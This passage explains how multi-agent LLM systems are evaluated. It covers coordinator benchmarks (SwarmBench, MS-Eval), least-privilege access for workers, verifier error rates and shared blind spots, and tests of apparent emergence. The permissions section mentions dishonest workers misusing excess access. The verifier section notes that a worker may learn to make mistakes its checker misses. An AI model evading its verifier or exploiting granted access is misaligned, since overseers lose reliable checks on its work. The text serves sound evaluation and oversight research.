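A team's success is also a poor measure of how well the coordinator managed it. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested coordinators on 400 problems from eight tasks. Three of the tasks mainly test how a coordinator divides work, three how it chooses and instructs workers, and two how it combines their results. The coordinator has to delegate because it cannot use tools, solve a problem itself or see some of the material. All the coordinators choose workers from the same pool of models.

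GPT-5.4 had the highest average score, 50.5, and led on six of the eight tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 43.5, and the weakest coordinator averaged 25.2. All the coordinators had the same pool of workers, so these gaps are reasonable evidence of differences between the coordinators themselves. Even the best scored only about 10 on two of the tasks, finding the causes of computer failures and a treasure hunt.

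The results are less informative about whether delegation beats working alone. The single agents came from the worker pool, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only coordinator also tested alone. It averaged 33.1 as a coordinator and 23.8 alone, but on downloading batches of files it scored 34.3 as a coordinator and 40.1 alone. The comparisons also do not hold computation equal.

Creating more workers did not necessarily save more time, because the coordinator has to wait for the slowest one. In *SwarmBench*, Kimi K2.5 ran the most workers at once, but Gemini 3 Flash achieved the largest speed-up with a moderate number.

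A language model also graded how well each coordinator divided, assigned and combined the work. Grades were lowest for combining results, especially among weaker coordinators. These grades are less reliable than the accuracy scores because they depend on the grading model's standard for a good process. Gao and colleagues did, however, compare its grades with those of human raters.

### MS-Eval: when to delegate

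*SwarmBench* forces the coordinator to delegate, so it cannot test whether a coordinator does the work itself when it should. Ding and colleagues tested this on 166 work tasks that require tools such as databases and course-management software. They judged that 89 tasks called for workers and 77 did not, and wrote an ideal delegation plan for each task. The under-delegation rate is the share of the 89 tasks in which a coordinator used no workers, and the over-delegation rate is the share of the 77 in which it used at least one.

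The table shows five of the eight models. The last two columns are the paper's scores converted to ratios, where 1 means the same result as the model working alone. Both ratios cover only tasks in which the coordinator used workers, and the cost ratio covers only the ones the coordinator solved.

| Coordinator | Under-delegation | Over-delegation | Match with ideal plans | Success ratio | Cost ratio |
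|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.9% | 64.9% | 51.1% | 1.03 | 1.47 |
| Kimi K3 | 50.5% | 16.8% | 34.1% | 1.29 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.3% | 29.8% | 31.4% | 0.85 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 93.5% | 41.0% | 0.74 | 2.65 |
| MiniMax M3 | 79.7% | 9.0% | 15.5% | 0.75 | 1.66 |

GPT-5.6 Sol delegated almost everything. It solved about a quarter fewer of the tasks it delegated than it did alone, at a far higher cost. Kimi K3 missed half of the opportunities to delegate but gained the most when it did. The last two columns cover different tasks for each model, because Kimi K3 delegated 57 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol delegated 154. Kimi K3 may also have benefited from test software based on Kimi Code, which its own developer made.

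Ding and colleagues then gave the ideal plans to another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. Under-delegation fell to 2.2% and over-delegation to 1.3%. The model took about 13% fewer critical steps than it did alone, but its success rate barely changed and the work cost more than three times as much.

The plans were therefore ideal only in a limited sense. They were designed mainly to run work in parallel and to keep long search results away from the coordinator, so a coordinator that departed from them to save money was not necessarily delegating badly. The benchmark's overall index multiplies a model's gains by how closely the model matched the plans. Kimi K3 ranks fourth on this index, although it was the only model to improve success, speed and cost together.

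### Giving workers only the access they need

A coordinator also decides which files and tools each worker may use. A worker with too little access cannot finish the job, but each extra permission increases the damage that a careless or dishonest worker could do. Checking whether the worker completed the task does not detect excess access, because a worker that needs one file to add up an invoice can also do it with access to 20. A record of the files it opened is not enough either, because it may have opened some that it did not need.

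*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) takes the missing information from skills, which are packages of written instructions that specify the steps, tools and files for a kind of job. A language model turned each skill into a concrete task with a step-by-step procedure. Another agent then solved the task by giving its workers the access that each step required. A judge model kept 2,871 of 4,413 records of this work. The researchers removed the procedures, then trained smaller models to coordinate workers by imitating the remaining records. Without the procedures, these models had to infer from the task what each worker needed.

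The table shows the results for a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters. A coordinator grants its workers access, and precision is the share of that access they needed. Chain-of-Agents and ToolMind are earlier training datasets for collaboration and tool use.

| Training data | Tasks completed | Tool precision | File precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 45.0% | 59.9% | 35.4% |
| Skills | 56.6% | 73.3% | 59.5% |
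| Chain-of-Agents | 48.1% | 55.2% | 22.4% |
| ToolMind | 46.5% | 42.3% | 24.1% |

Training on the two earlier datasets slightly raised the number of completed tasks but made the permissions less precise. If only task completion had been measured, training on either dataset would have looked like an improvement. Training on skills improved both task completion and precision, but about 40% of the file access was still unnecessary by the benchmark's standard. Precision alone is also an insufficient measure, because a coordinator could score perfectly by granting access to one necessary file and withholding the rest.

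The training data depended on the judge model's decisions. A second model judged 100 of the records and agreed with the first on 91% of them. This shows that the two models apply similar standards, but they may also make the same mistakes.

### How reliable is the verifier?

Two error rates describe a verifier: how often it rejects good work and how often it accepts bad work. If a worker is right with probability $p$, and the verifier wrongly rejects a share $f$ of good work and catches a share $c$ of errors, the share of accepted work that is right is

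$$\frac{p(1-f)}{p(1-f) + (1-p)(1-c)}.$$

Suppose the worker is right 80% of the time and the verifier wrongly rejects 10% of good work. Of 100 answers, 80 are right, and the verifier accepts 72 of them. If it catches 70% of errors, it also accepts 6 bad answers, so $72/78$, or about 92%, of the accepted work is right. If the verifier makes many of the same mistakes as the worker and catches only 20% of errors, it rejects 8 good answers but only 4 bad ones. It accepts the other 16 bad answers, so $72/88$, or about 82%, of the accepted work is right, barely better than the 80% without a check.

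A single accuracy figure can hide this problem. The second verifier gives the correct verdict on 76 of the 100 answers, fewer than the 80 a verifier would get right by approving everything. Researchers should therefore report the two error rates separately.

Blind spots also determine whether a second verifier is worth adding. Suppose two verifiers each catch 70% of errors, and the coordinator accepts an answer only if both approve it. If the verifiers make mistakes independently, about 97% of the accepted work is right. If the second always reaches the same verdict as the first, the figure is 92%, the same as with one verifier.

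Sajjadi Mohammadabadi measured how much two small models tend to be right and wrong on the same questions. Compared with using Llama 3.1 8B alone, mixing it with Qwen2.5 7B lowered the correlation between agents' correct answers by 0.175, but raised the accuracy of a vote by only 0.3 percentage points. Adding a model that makes different mistakes helps only if it is also good enough to outweigh them. Kim and colleagues found a similar drawback in teams under a coordinator, where mixed teams scored on average 12.6 points below teams that used only the stronger model.

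A model can fail to solve a problem and still recognize a wrong solution, so its failures at solving problems are only indirect evidence of how well it verifies. Researchers can test verification directly by collecting wrong answers from several workers, mixing them with right ones, and comparing how often the verifier accepts each worker's mistakes. A much higher rate for a worker from the verifier's own model family would suggest that the two share blind spots. Researchers should repeat the test after training, since a worker may have learned to make mistakes that the verifier misses.

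Discussion can also produce shared errors. In the *PACE* experiment on exam questions, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B agreed on a wrong answer after debating on 16.4% of questions, while five independent answers agreed on a wrong answer on 2.4%. A coordinator that accepted every unanimous answer would therefore have accepted many more wrong answers after the debate.

In Kim and colleagues' experiments, having a coordinator check the work removed the harm of combining unchecked work but did not make teams more reliable than a single agent. Agents that worked separately failed 63.0% of tasks, coordinated teams 53.7% and single agents 53.4%. The study also reports that errors grew 17.2-fold among separate agents and 4.4-fold in coordinated teams, but these figures estimate the extra computation that failures caused, so they make the benefit of checking easy to overstate.

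### Controls for claims of emergence

A group of agents can appear to organize itself by chance. If five agents each choose one of five jobs at random, they will choose five different jobs in about 4% of runs, so anyone who looks through enough runs will probably find this perfect division of labour. A transcript of one impressive run is therefore weak evidence that the agents organized themselves. Researchers should report how often the pattern appears in all their runs, and preferably whether it persists when the agents work with partners they didn't train with.

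Researchers also need to compare the group with agents that work in isolation, as SwarmWorld did, and with agents that share an environment but cannot exchange messages. Both comparisons should use the same budget. Even then, better results with messages do not show that the agents used the information in the messages.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a puzzle in which five agents had to choose one of four candidates. Every agent saw the same four pieces of evidence, which favoured a wrong candidate, and two of the six private pieces, which favoured the right one. A single agent with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time.

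| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Vote over 30 answers, no messages | 1.0% |
| Debate | 18.2% |
| Debate with messages from other puzzles | 24.8% |
| Random guessing | 25.0% |

The debate did better than the vote, but probably not because the agents pooled their evidence. Irrelevant messages helped even more, and neither kind of debate did better than guessing. All the agents mentioned all their private evidence in only 6.0% of puzzles. Most likely, messages of any kind made the agents less likely to stick with the wrong candidate. When an agent and its four partners all favoured that candidate, the agent changed its mind 4.4% of the time in the real debate and 63.0% of the time with irrelevant messages. The comparison between the two debates is not exact, because the irrelevant messages also used 48% more tokens.

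Researchers have to disclose the prompts and roles they give agents, because small changes to them can produce behaviour that looks spontaneous. In *MS-EVAL*, when DeepSeek V4 Flash had general-purpose workers, such as an explorer and a coder, it used them in 9.0% of the tasks that did not call for workers. The rate rose to 57.1%, with no further training, when the designers instead offered specialists, such as a financial analyst and a report builder. Researchers also need to record shared files and actions, because messages alone may not reveal coordination.
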